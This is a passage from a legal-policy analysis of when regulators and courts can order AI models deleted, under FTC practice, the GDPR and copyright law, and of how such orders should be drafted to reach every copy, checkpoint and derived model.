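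The FTC therefore has a reasonable chance of winning deletion if it can identify a model that a company built mainly on deceptively obtained data and is still using. It would have a much harder time against a frontier model. Even *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) concludes that deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in some cases of this kind, such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI.

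### Erasure under the GDPR

European data protection authorities can issue orders to a company without its consent or a court's permission, though the company can appeal to a national court. Article 58(2) of the GDPR lets them warn or fine a company, order it to bring its processing into line with the law, limit or ban the processing, and order it to erase personal data. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if none of the people concerned has asked for it.

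The list does not mention AI models. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, what should happen to a model trained on unlawfully processed data. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model itself, or both, as long as the measure is proportionate.

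This is the clearest official statement in Europe that a regulator can have a model destroyed. National authorities must take the utmost account of it, but it does not bind judges. It also does not specify which power in Article 58(2) would support the order. The power to order erasure is the obvious candidate, but it covers only "personal data", so the authority would have to show that the model contains some.

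If the model contains no personal data, the authority could try using its broader power to make a company bring its processing into line with the law. The EDPB gives this some support by saying that authorities can still impose corrective measures for the unlawful training even if the developer has made the model anonymous. But it also says that the GDPR does not apply to running such a model if the use involves no personal data, and that the earlier violation should not affect this use. A company would rely on that passage to argue that it may be fined but can keep its model.

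### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models contain no personal data. These models break text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, so even a person's name may end up in several pieces. In training, the models learn statistical relationships between tokens. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor the relationships identify anyone, and the attacks that extract personal information from models may take too much effort to matter legally.

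This would greatly limit deletion. If the authority is right, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The main reply is that information about a person is still about that person when a computer stores it in an unfamiliar form, just as a compressed file can contain names that nobody can read until they open it. The EDPB takes this view, saying that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that people can sometimes extract it with reasonable effort or even by accident. It cites research on such extraction, including a 2021 experiment in which Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with people's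 names, phone numbers and email addresses.

The EDPB says an authority has to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or not, by querying the model. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

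The EDPB's position is more convincing than Hamburg's. A chatbot without web access can usually give a well-known politician's date of birth and career, and this information presumably comes from the model itself. A frontier developer would probably struggle to show that its model is anonymous. But a small model that estimates payment risk from a few averages might well pass the EDPB's test for anonymity, even if the company trained it entirely on unlawful data. The data-based argument for deletion is strongest for such a model, because the whole model results from the violation, yet the GDPR's power to order erasure may not cover it.

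An investigator who wants a model deleted should therefore try to extract personal data from it early and keep a record of the prompts and answers. But finding a few people's details does not prove that the whole model must be deleted. The authority would still need to explain why the company could not remove those details or retrain the model.

National law may give an authority further arguments. For example, the EDPB cites an Italian rule that forbids the use of data processed in violation of data protection law. Companies that use someone else's model may also be affected. They are supposed to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and they cannot easily claim ignorance if an authority or court has already found a violation.

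### Destruction under copyright law

A copyright owner can ask a US court to order destruction under an express statutory power, which no American regulator has. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a judge impound infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction in the final judgment. It also covers "articles by means of which" someone can reproduce such copies. Congress had in mind things like printing plates and film negatives.

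A model could fall under either part. In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights can be copies. American law defines a copy as something that fixes a work in a stable form from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. Weights are stable files, they write, and a filter that blocks an output does not remove the work from them. They compare weights to the files in *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a case about unauthorised levels for a video game. The files contained only instructions for the game's software, but the court found that they infringed.

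The comparison works only for texts and images that someone can extract from the model, which are probably a small part of what most models were trained on. The "articles" part of section 503 may be easier to satisfy, since the model needs only to be a means of making infringing copies. A judge could still refuse, because under the section a court "may" order destruction but does not have to.

The copyright owner first has to prove infringement, and the developer will claim fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. Two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training in June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, the judge found that training was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not, which helps explain why the later settlement left the models intact. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* stressed the lack of evidence that Meta's model had harmed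 the market for the plaintiffs' books. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), he did not analyse whether the weights were copies. Other American judges could take a different view of both fair use and whether weights are copies.

### Munich and London

Two courts, one in Germany and one in England, ruled within a week of each other on whether a model is a copy. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and ChatGPT's answers were reproductions under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the judges accepted that a European exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble training data, but not the training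 itself. They did not think it mattered exactly how the model memorises.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability was importing into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the law, but found that this model was not an infringing copy because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Stability's use of copies of the photos in training did not make the model an infringing copy.

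The GEMA and Getty judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA showed that people could get the lyrics out of the model. Getty did not rely on any stored picture, arguing that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). An English judge who saw good evidence of memorisation might agree with the judges in Munich, and a German judge without such evidence might well reject a claim like GEMA's.

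Neither court ordered the destruction of a model. GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages to be set later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests OpenAI could comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions. But section 98 of the German Copyright Act lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate. If higher courts agree that a model is a copy, a later claimant could ask for the model to be destroyed.

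OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. A win for Getty might have limited effect because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, only the downloadable version of the model enters Britain. Stability runs the web version on servers abroad, so the ruling presumably wouldn't cover it, and the company could stop offering the download in Britain.

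### Which authority can order deletion

South Korea's data protection commission is the only authority in the table known to have imposed deletion on an operating company without its agreement. The European Commission is not in the table because the AI Act gives it no express power to order deletion.

| Who can order deletion | What it must find | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, after its own hearing | A past or present unfair or deceptive practice, reasonably related to the model | Settlements and one order against a bankrupt company that did not respond |
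| US federal court, at the FTC's request under section 13(b) | A present or imminent violation | Agreed orders only |
| EU data protection authorities | Unlawful processing and, for the erasure power, personal data in the model | Supported by the EDPB's opinion; no known order against a frontier model |
| South Korea's data protection commission | Use of data sent without users' consent | One imposed order, against Alipay |
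| US court, in a copyright case | Infringement, and that the model is a copy or a means of making copies | Requested by the *New York Times*; no known order |
| German court, in a copyright case | That the model contains an unlawful copy | Found in Munich, under appeal; no destruction ordered |
| English court, in a copyright case | That the model is an infringing copy | Rejected by the High Court; Getty has permission to appeal |

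## Deciding whether deletion fits the violation

Suppose an investigator has shown that a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, and the law would probably support a deletion order. The regulator could still choose a milder remedy, such as fining the company, making it delete only the data, limiting what the model may do, or ordering changes to the model. Unlike a fine, which the regulator can refund if it turns out to be wrong, deletion can't be undone once the last copy is destroyed. The regulator therefore has to be clear about what deletion would achieve before choosing a remedy.

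### Taking back gains and removing a danger

Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (forthcoming in the *UC Irvine Law Review*) that data-based and use-based deletion are "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics" (quoted in Kaminski's Jotwell review).

Data-based deletion follows the principle behind disgorgement, that nobody should profit from breaking the law. The regulator has to prove that the company obtained or used the data unlawfully and that the data went into the model. The model itself may be harmless or even useful.

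Use-based deletion follows the principle behind product recalls, that a product likely to hurt many people should not be on the market. It can apply even if the company did nothing wrong when it built the model. To recall a heater, an authority must show what Lee calls "a pattern of hazardous defect", meaning a fault that keeps appearing in normal or foreseeable use. It does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

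The two kinds of case therefore need different evidence. If a company trains a hiring model on its own lawfully held staff records and the model keeps rejecting older applicants, a regulator could study the training data without finding a ground for data-based deletion. It would do better to collect rejected applications. Jeremy Straub, a critic of the remedy, noted in Lawfare in 2023 that FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter had already suggested deletion for biased decisions and price collusion, where the data may be lawful. The FTC's later case against Rite Aid partly followed this approach.

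Lee also points out that recalls are more demanding in more serious cases. A manufacturer may only have to add a warning label or make a small repair, or it may have to stop production and offer refunds. Manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, sometimes after a hint from the regulator. A company with a harmful chatbot could similarly warn users, add a filter, retrain the model on corrected examples or take it off the market.

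Once the company has withdrawn the model, deleting it adds little protection, because the model does no harm while nobody runs it. Deletion is worth adding if the regulator has good reason to think the company will keep using the model in secret, or if a thief could do great damage with the weights. Regulators should therefore rarely order deletion over how a model is used. The decision is harder when a model was built on unlawful data.

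### What a company keeps if the model survives

In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not undo the extra value that the data had given YouTube's prediction algorithm. A company that pays a fine and erases the dataset but continues to sell the model keeps most of what it gained by breaking the law.

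Utsunomiya and colleagues measure this gain by what the company would have spent to get equally good data lawfully. They add that the company gains a head start, because the data helped it reach the market sooner. Deleting the files afterwards takes away neither advantage. The company can even use the surviving model to generate training data for the next one.

The head start a developer gains from unlawful data is a better reason to delay a model than to delete it. If the data saved nine months, the regulator could cancel the advantage by keeping the model off the market for nine months. But the regulator would have to know how much time the data saved, and the developer would dispute any estimate.

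Deleting a model also stops harm that would continue after the dataset is gone. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim pieces of training data from ChatGPT. A model can also harm people whose data the company never had. A company might train a model on unlawfully obtained records to guess people's health, religion or sexual orientation from their shopping, then use it on people who weren't in those records. A fine for collecting the records would not stop the company from using the model.

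Such harms are also hard to price, and American courts are often reluctant to put a dollar value on lost privacy. A person's location history may be worth very little to an advertiser but could lead a stalker to their door. A regulator that orders deletion does not have to put that risk in dollars. This is convenient, but it also makes it easy to order deletion without considering whether the harm is large.

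### The "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because even a tiny amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be deleted. The rule applies regardless of how much the data contributed to the model, whether the company knew about it, or whether the model is harming anyone.

He illustrates the problem with Shakespeare. The complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's share would be:

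1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion = 0.000009%.

If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the usual wording of FTC deletion orders would have required OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model's ability to write software or translate contracts hardly depends on his plays. The same would be true if OpenAI had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post.

Ordinary disgorgement is much narrower than model deletion. It normally takes only the net profit from the wrong, and the claimant has to provide evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit. Destroying a model when a thousandth of its value comes from unlawful data goes far beyond this.

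Wilf-Townsend expects two bad effects if courts apply the rule to large models. Companies may not build useful models if one overlooked document could force them to delete the whole model. Anyone with a small claim could also threaten the developer's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than their loss. He accepts that the FTC's past orders were plausibly reasonable, since they seem to have concerned specialised models that relied heavily on the unlawful data. But private plaintiffs have no reason to limit their demands for deletion to such cases.

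He proposes a test based on the principles American judges already use for injunctions. The test would also be useful in Europe, where the EDPB accepts deletion only if it is proportionate.

The regulator first estimates roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate, but a regulator should still be more careful about deletion than a private plaintiff. A plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell the company permission to keep the model, so a very valuable model would probably not be deleted. A regulator can hardly accept money to let a violation continue, so its order may destroy a model that even the victims would have preferred to let the company keep in return for payment.

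If the unlawful data accounts for only a small part of a model's value, deletion needs further justification, such as the company's culpability. In its case over Amazon's voice assistant, the FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly discovered it was keeping location data customers had asked it to delete, and did not fix the problem. A company that behaves like this deserves less protection from a harsh remedy than one that bought a dataset in good faith, because training data often passes through several suppliers and a developer cannot always trace every item.

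The regulator then compares the hardship of deleting the model with the hardship of keeping it. Wilf-Townsend's analogy is a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. If the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive, and the builder did not know about it, courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay. Otherwise they often order the owner to remove or alter it. With a model, the regulator also has to consider people outside the dispute, such as patients who benefit from a medical model or thousands of writers who each lost a little.

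Finally, the regulator considers whether a less drastic remedy would work. The company could filter the model's outputs, fine-tune it, or pay a fee each time it reproduces protected material. It could also try machine unlearning, although current methods are unreliable. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss similar options and add training-data attribution, tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. For harms from social media and chatbots, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends data deletion and disgorgement alongside bans on unsafe features, safer default settings and limits on data collection.

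Milder remedies can be more work for the regulator than deletion. With a filter, for example, someone has to decide how many leaks are acceptable, measure them and return to court when there are too many. Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion may sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer.

### Measuring what the data was worth

Kaminski doubts the first step of the test. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on anything, and she thinks the difficulty of working out how much value came from the unlawful data could undo that benefit.

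Deciding whether deletion fits the violation can be difficult. Suppose a company trained a face recognition model on 10 million photos. Seven million came from public datasets, and the other 3 million (30%) came from users of its photo app, whose pictures it had promised not to use. The model identifies 95% of faces correctly. It would identify 90% if trained only on the public photos, 88% if trained only on the users' photos, and almost none without any training.

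The company's expert would say that removing the users' photos lowers accuracy by only 5 points out of 95, so they account for about 5% of the model's performance. The regulator's expert might calculate a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two datasets, it averages what the users' photos add if they come first (88 points) and what they add if they come second (5 points):

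(88 + 5) ÷ 2 = 46.5 points, and 46.5 ÷ 95 = 49%.

Neither expert has made a mistake. A third expert could add that any competitor can download the public photos and reach 90%, so customers choose this company only for the last five percentage points. On that view, nearly all of the model's commercial advantage comes from the users' photos.

The calculation gets much harder for a large model. An exact Shapley value requires training the model on every possible combination of datasets, and with 20 datasets there are more than a million combinations. Approximations require less computation, but a single extra training run of a frontier model could cost more than most fines.

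Kaminski's doubt is therefore justified if the regulator needs an exact share. But Wilf-Townsend asks only whether the share is large or small, and courts have made such rough estimates before. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn* (1940), the Supreme Court approved an award of one fifth of a film's net profits to the playwrights whose work the studio had copied, because the stars and the production accounted for most of the film's success. In American disgorgement law, once the claimant has given a reasonable estimate, any remaining uncertainty counts against the wrongdoer.

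The company's own records may be better evidence than either expert's formula. Emails about why engineers wanted the photos, or about what the company offered to pay for similar ones, show what it thought the photos were worth before it had a reason to understate their value.

### A face recognition model and a language model

A hypothetical language model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, provides a comparison with the face recognition model. Of those tokens, 0.1%, or 15 billion, came from an archive the developer had no right to use. The costs are also assumptions.

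| | Face recognition model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful share of the data | 30% | 0.1% |
| Value from that data | Probably large, because competitors do not have the photos | Probably small, unless the archive gave the model a rare skill |
| Culpability | High, since the company broke a promise to its users | Low if a broker lied about the archive, high if the developer copied it after failing to get a licence |
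| Cost of deletion | $200,000 for retraining and a few weeks' delay for customers | $200 million for retraining and disruption for thousands of businesses |
| Alternatives | Retrain on the public photos | Pay the owner, filter outputs, leave the archive out of the next model |
| Likely decision | Delete | Keep the model, with payment and conditions |

The face recognition company has little reason to object to deletion. It can have a replacement model ready within weeks, and if the users' photos mattered as little as its expert says, the new model will be almost as good.

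The language model is harder to judge, partly because 0.1% sounds smaller than it is. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 per book. At that rate, 15 billion tokens would fill about 125,000 books. The owner of such an archive has lost something substantial and deserves substantial payment, but this does not mean that most of the model's abilities came from the archive.

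Different facts could reverse the decision. The harm to patients might outweigh even a $200 million loss if the archive held medical records, people could extract patients' details from the model, and every filter the developer tried had failed. If the developer could then show that it had fixed the leaks, the case for deletion would be weak again. The percentage helps the regulator estimate value but should not decide the case by itself.

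Lee's criticism of deletion applies especially to the language model. She argues that deletion often has little effect on the real wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the supply chain, and can hurt innocent companies that built products on the model. Suppose the broker stole the archive and gave the developer forged licences. Under a deletion order, the broker would keep its fee, but the developer would lose its model, and a small company that had built a hospital tool on it would have to switch to another model and repeat its tests. Similarly, an order to delete Clarifai's models in 2019 would have barely affected OkCupid, which had handed over the photos.

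This objection is weaker if the developer could have checked the data. A large AI company can demand proof from its suppliers, whereas the patients whose records are for sale usually do not know the broker exists. If developers risk losing their models, they will check more carefully, and dishonest brokers will lose customers. Lee herself accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

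A regulator can also reduce the damage to other businesses by giving them several months to switch before the deletion deadline. That would be reasonable for a copyright violation, but much less so if the model is leaking patients' records, because the leaks would continue during those months.

### Whether breaking the law pays

The test may lead a regulator to let the developer keep the language model. But other developers may conclude from that decision that taking data without permission is worth the risk.

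Assume that a licence for the archive costs $50 million. A developer that takes the archive without one has a 20% chance of being caught, and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

20% × $100 million = $20 million.

That is $30 million less than the licence, so breaking the law pays on average, even though the fine is twice the price of the licence. Now suppose the regulator also orders the developer to delete the model, and retraining costs $200 million:

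20% × ($100 million + $200 million) = $60 million.

The licence is now $10 million cheaper than the risk, and a developer that cares only about money will buy it.

In this example, the two main arguments for data-based deletion lead to different answers. The $100 million fine already takes back twice the $50 million the developer saved, but it is too small to deter violations because four out of five violators pay nothing. A regulator that wants deterrence but justifies a deletion order as disgorgement will have trouble defending the order against a company that can show how little it gained.

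Fines can also deter violations. With a 20% chance of detection, any fine above $250 million would make the licence cheaper than the expected penalty, without destroying the model. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a large enough fine could deter as well as deletion, but sees no reason to expect that existing fines and damages are that high. For most first offences, the FTC cannot impose a fine. In this example, deletion without a fine would carry an expected penalty of only $40 million, less than the price of the licence.

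Better detection would also help. If regulators caught half of all violators, the expected penalty from the $100 million fine would equal the price of the licence. If they also ordered deletion, catching about 17% would be enough. Routine questions about where training data came from may therefore deter as much as a harsher remedy, and they do no harm to companies that obey the law.

The same arithmetic supports Wilf-Townsend's worry about excessive penalties. Suppose the unlawful material is a few hundred essays that the developer could have licensed for $10,000. Deletion alone still has an expected cost of $40 million, or 4,000 times the price of the licence. A developer facing that risk might spend millions checking harmless documents, or avoid whole categories of useful data. Penalties larger than the harm make sense when many violators go unpunished, but Wilf-Townsend argues that they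 must still bear some relation to the harm.

The example leaves out several things. Retraining takes months, and the income lost in that time could exceed the $200 million. But a start-up with $30 million can't lose more than that, so neither a larger fine nor deletion would deter it much. Its founders might also reasonably expect to sell the company before anyone investigates.

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer still needs the model when the order arrives. Several companies in the FTC's cases no longer needed theirs. A developer that has already replaced the model will not spend $200 million retraining it, so the expected penalty falls back to $20 million. Deletion then deters only if the order also covers newer models made from the old one.

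## Writing an order that reaches every copy and derived model

When a regulator orders a company to delete a model, the result depends on the order's wording, because the company can keep any file that the definitions don't cover. The FTC's past orders are the obvious templates, but the FTC wrote most of them for companies with a few small models. Some of their phrases would have odd effects at a developer with hundreds of large ones.

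### Which data the order covers

In the Everalbum order, the FTC defined the data as biometric information the company had collected from users of the Ever app. That definition is easy to apply to a company with one app. As in the WW and Kurbo settlement, later consent did not protect models. Everalbum could keep the face embeddings of users who consented before the 90-day deadline, but not a model trained on those users' photos.

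A language model developer would find it harder to locate its data. Before training, engineers remove duplicates, filter out poor text, translate some of the rest, mix it with other datasets and break everything into tokens. By then, the unlawful dataset may no longer exist as a recognisable file. The order should therefore identify the data by source, dates and known file names, and explicitly include cleaned, translated, labelled and reworded versions. It should also specify what happens if the company lawfully obtained the same text elsewhere, because popular texts appear in many datasets.

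### Affected work product

The FTC has used different wording in its orders to define which models a company must delete. The Cambridge Analytica order, which Jotwell quotes, covered "any information or work product" that originated even partly from the data. Wilf-Townsend points out that this could include things that aren't models, such as a marketing report. Everalbum had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data. The FTC's *Decision* on Avast covered models "developed by Jumpshot based on the Jumpshot Data", so it would not have covered a model that Jumpshot's parent company had built from the same data.

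The Everalbum wording, "developed using", is broader than "trained on". Engineers might use a dataset to choose between two versions of a model, or to find good settings on small trial models before an expensive training run. They might also train a filter on the dataset and use it to select web pages for every later training set. The company would then have developed its final models partly with the unlawful data, even though it never trained them on that data. If a developer had 300 models and every one built since 2024 depended on such a filter, the order could cover nearly all 300.

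The words "models or algorithms" are also too narrow because they leave out synthetic data, which is text or images generated by one model and used to train another. A company could delete a model, keep its output and train a replacement on that. The older Cambridge Analytica wording would have covered synthetic data as "information".

The Ring order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limits the models it covers to those "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant". This rewards poor records, because a developer that never logged which datasets went into which models could identify few of them. A regulator that accepts this wording should also require a documented search and presume that a model is affected if its training records are missing.

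### Deadlines, third parties and sworn statements

Cambridge Analytica had 10 days to delete its models, Avast had 20 and Everalbum had 90. Engineers can delete a known file in minutes, but finding every copy at a large developer could take weeks. If the deadline is too short, the company may swear that it has deleted every copy before it has checked, but a deadline that is too long gives it time to distil the model into a new one.

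Separate deadlines would solve most of this. The company would have to stop using, copying and training from the model at once, deliver an inventory within 30 days and finish deleting within 90. The immediate stop matters most in a settlement, because the FTC normally can't make an order final until the public comment period ends. Everalbum promised to comply from the day it signed, but it risked civil penalties only for violations after the order became final.

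The Everalbum order binds the company's officers, agents and employees, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who has actual notice of the order. This wording follows the federal rule on injunctions. Such an order would probably cover a cloud company that stores the developer's backups, once it has received a copy of the order, but would not normally cover a customer that bought its own copy of the model years ago and runs it independently.

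Avast had 20 days to "instruct" everyone who had received browsing data from Jumpshot to delete the data and any models derived from it. It then had to swear that it had sent the instructions and give the FTC the correspondence. Like Rite Aid, Avast did not have to ensure that the recipients complied. The clause also covered only companies that had received data, so Avast would not have had to instruct a company that had bought only a finished model.

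A stronger clause would require the developer to name everyone who has received the model or the data, and to use every contractual right it has against them. The developer might be able to end a licence, demand the files back or refuse updates. The regulator could use the list to issue its own orders to the recipients, as South Korea's commission did with Alipay.

Everalbum's sworn statement did not have to list the models it had deleted. Without a list, a company that never had an affected model could truthfully swear that it had deleted every one. The WW and Kurbo settlement shows how this could arise. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the FTC had not alleged that the companies trained any algorithm on the children's data, and that nobody had identified an affected model.

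The statement should therefore list every model the company checked, including those it decided to keep, with its reasons. A named executive should sign it. Ring's chief executive had to sign one only if deletion was technically infeasible, and could rely on experts if that was reasonable. The list of models to delete belongs in the order itself. Under Everalbum's agreement, no outside understanding may "vary or contradict" its terms, so an email in which FTC staff agreed to spare a model would not protect the company.

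### An inventory for a trillion-parameter model

If a developer's largest model had one trillion parameters, the finished weights would take up two terabytes. A training checkpoint would be much larger, because engineers need more than the weights to resume training after a crash. In a common setup, the checkpoint stores a 2-byte working weight for each parameter, a more precise 4-byte copy of that weight, and two 4-byte running averages of recent adjustments. The precise copies and the averages are called the optimizer state.

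2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

14 bytes × 1 trillion = 14 terabytes

One hundred such checkpoints take up 1,400 terabytes. The optimizer state includes a full set of weights, so a company that deleted "the model" but kept the optimizer state could restore the model almost immediately.

The other amounts in the table are also assumptions. The last column applies the Everalbum wording.

| Item | Amount | Total | Who holds it | Does the order bind the holder? |
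|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 100 × 14 TB | 1,400 TB | The developer, on rented storage | Yes |
| Serving copies in eight data centres | 160 × 2 TB | 320 TB | The developer and two cloud companies | Yes; the cloud companies probably once they have notice |
| Compressed versions | 40 × 0.5 TB | 20 TB | The same | The same |
| Backups of checkpoints | 20 × 14 TB | 280 TB | A storage company | Probably, once it has notice |
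| Fine-tuned versions hosted for customers | 500 × 0.01 TB | 5 TB | The developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuned versions on customers' own machines | 3 × 2 TB | 6 TB | Three customers | Not normally |
| The developer's own distilled models | 4 × 0.2 TB | 0.8 TB | The developer | Yes, but it may dispute that they are covered |
| Synthetic data for successors | 2 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 8 TB | The developer | Yes, but the definition leaves the data out |
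| A successor trained on that data | 1 × 2 TB | 2 TB | The developer | Yes, but it may dispute that it is covered |
| Models that outsiders distilled | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The known items add up to about 2,042 terabytes, but one compressed copy of 0.5 terabytes is enough to run the model. A company could therefore delete 99.9% of the files by size and still have a working model.

Serving copies are easy to delete because they disappear when engineers load another model onto the machines. Backups are harder because many companies protect them from ransomware by storing them so that nobody can alter or erase them for a fixed period. The order could let such backups expire on schedule if the company immediately destroys the keys needed to decrypt them.

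When a developer hosts fine-tuned versions of a model for customers, it often stores only the changes that fine-tuning made to the original weights, so the files are small. These files do nothing on their own, but they work again with any surviving copy of the original. A company could hide a model the same way, by saving only the differences between its weights and those of a public model with the same structure, then arguing that a list of differences is not a model. The order should therefore cover any file from which someone could reconstruct the weights, alone or together with other files.

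Some copies never appear in an official inventory. A researcher may have put one on a university cluster for a joint project, in which case that researcher is probably the best source of information about it. A former subsidiary may also have kept a copy after a sale. The Everalbum order covers "successors and assigns", which helps if the company sells its business, and requires the company to report mergers, sales and similar changes within 14 days.

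### Successor models

Developers use old models to build new ones. They can use an old model to write training examples for the new one, grade its answers or remove bad text from its data. In Wilf-Townsend's example, developers trained face-analysis software on synthetic images that they had made partly with models trained on real faces.

Suppose an unlawful archive makes up 0.1% of the training data for model A. Model A then writes 20% of the training data for model B, and B writes 20% of the data for model C. If the archive's share passes down in proportion, it is:

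B: 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%

C: 0.02% × 20% = 0.004%

By the tenth successor, the share is about one part in ten billion, but "in whole or in part", read literally, still covers that model. The company would have to delete every later model in the line and start again from an older, unaffected model, if it still had one.

The calculation is crude, because a small share of the training data can have a large effect. If model B learned most of its chemistry from A's answers, it could gain most of A's skill in chemistry even if those answers were 1% of its data. An order that covers only model A would therefore be easy to evade. The company could distil A into a new model, delete A on time and truthfully swear that it had complied.

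A regulator has several ways to draw the line:

| Where the order stops | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At a list of named models | Exactly those models | Misses any model the regulator hasn't heard of |
| At models that started from the same weights | Fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions | Misses distilled models and those trained on synthetic data |
| At a share of training data, such as 1% from the model's outputs | Most distilled models | The threshold is arbitrary, and the company can stay just below it |
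| At a date | Anything made from the model after the company learned of the investigation | Misses successors the company had already built |
| Where the link to the violation becomes too weak | Successors that owe much of their value to the data | Experts can disagree about every model |

The weak-link test comes from the law of disgorgement. As Wilf-Townsend explains, courts award profits under that law only if they are not "unduly remote" from the wrong. An engineer deciding which files to erase would struggle to apply that standard, though it is sensible for a judge dividing up money. An order that relied on it could also fail under the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in LabMD, that a company must be able to tell what an order requires. A regulator could use the test to decide which successors to pursue, and then name those models in the order.

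Evidence about how data affects derived models may eventually help regulators decide which ones an order should cover. In the MIT thesis *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, Struckman studied what happens to fine-tuned models when the developer of the original deletes some data and retrains. In experiments with models that recognise dog breeds and aircraft manufacturers, the effect varied between updates. This is a reason to let a company argue that a particular derived model should be kept. But small image classifiers are very different from frontier models, and the company should have to provide the evidence.

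For most cases of data-based deletion, it would work best for the order to name the known models and cover every model that started from their weights. It would also cover any model that the company trained on their outputs after learning of the investigation, however small their share of the training data. For models trained on those outputs earlier, the order would set a threshold and let the company apply for exceptions. The company could then keep a distant successor that it had built in good faith, but it could not evade the order by distilling a named model once it knew of the investigation.

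Use-based deletion needs a different rule for which models to delete, because the regulator is worried about what the model can do. If the danger is that a model helps people make weapons, the order should cover a distilled model with the same skill, even if the developer trained it years earlier. The developer could keep a small translation model made from the same weights if tests show that it lacks the skill.

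### Duties to keep a model

A company may have a legal duty to keep the files that the regulator wants it to delete. In a lawsuit over training data, for example, the model is evidence because the plaintiffs may want to test whether it reproduces their work. A company that destroys it risks court sanctions, and in some circumstances its staff could face criminal charges.

In May 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The newspaper had also asked the court to order the models destroyed, so the court could require OpenAI to preserve a model for years and then delete it.

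The Everalbum order handles such conflicts quite well. It let the company keep photos, embeddings and models if a law or court order required it to. The company had to tell the FTC in detail what it had kept and why, delete the material within 30 days after the duty ended, and then send another sworn statement. The Avast order has a similar exception, but only for browsing data. Read literally, the order would make the company delete a model within 20 days even if a court had ordered the company to preserve it.

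The Everalbum exception also lets the company keep material "as requested by a government agency", without saying which agency or requiring a binding demand. An intelligence agency that used a frontier model could therefore ask the developer to keep it. A better exception would apply only to binding legal duties, limit the company to keeping what the duty requires, and require the regulator's written agreement for anything else. A court that needs to test a model can usually do so with one encrypted copy rather than a hundred checkpoints. The court or an independent custodian should hold the key, and all other use of the copy should be banned.

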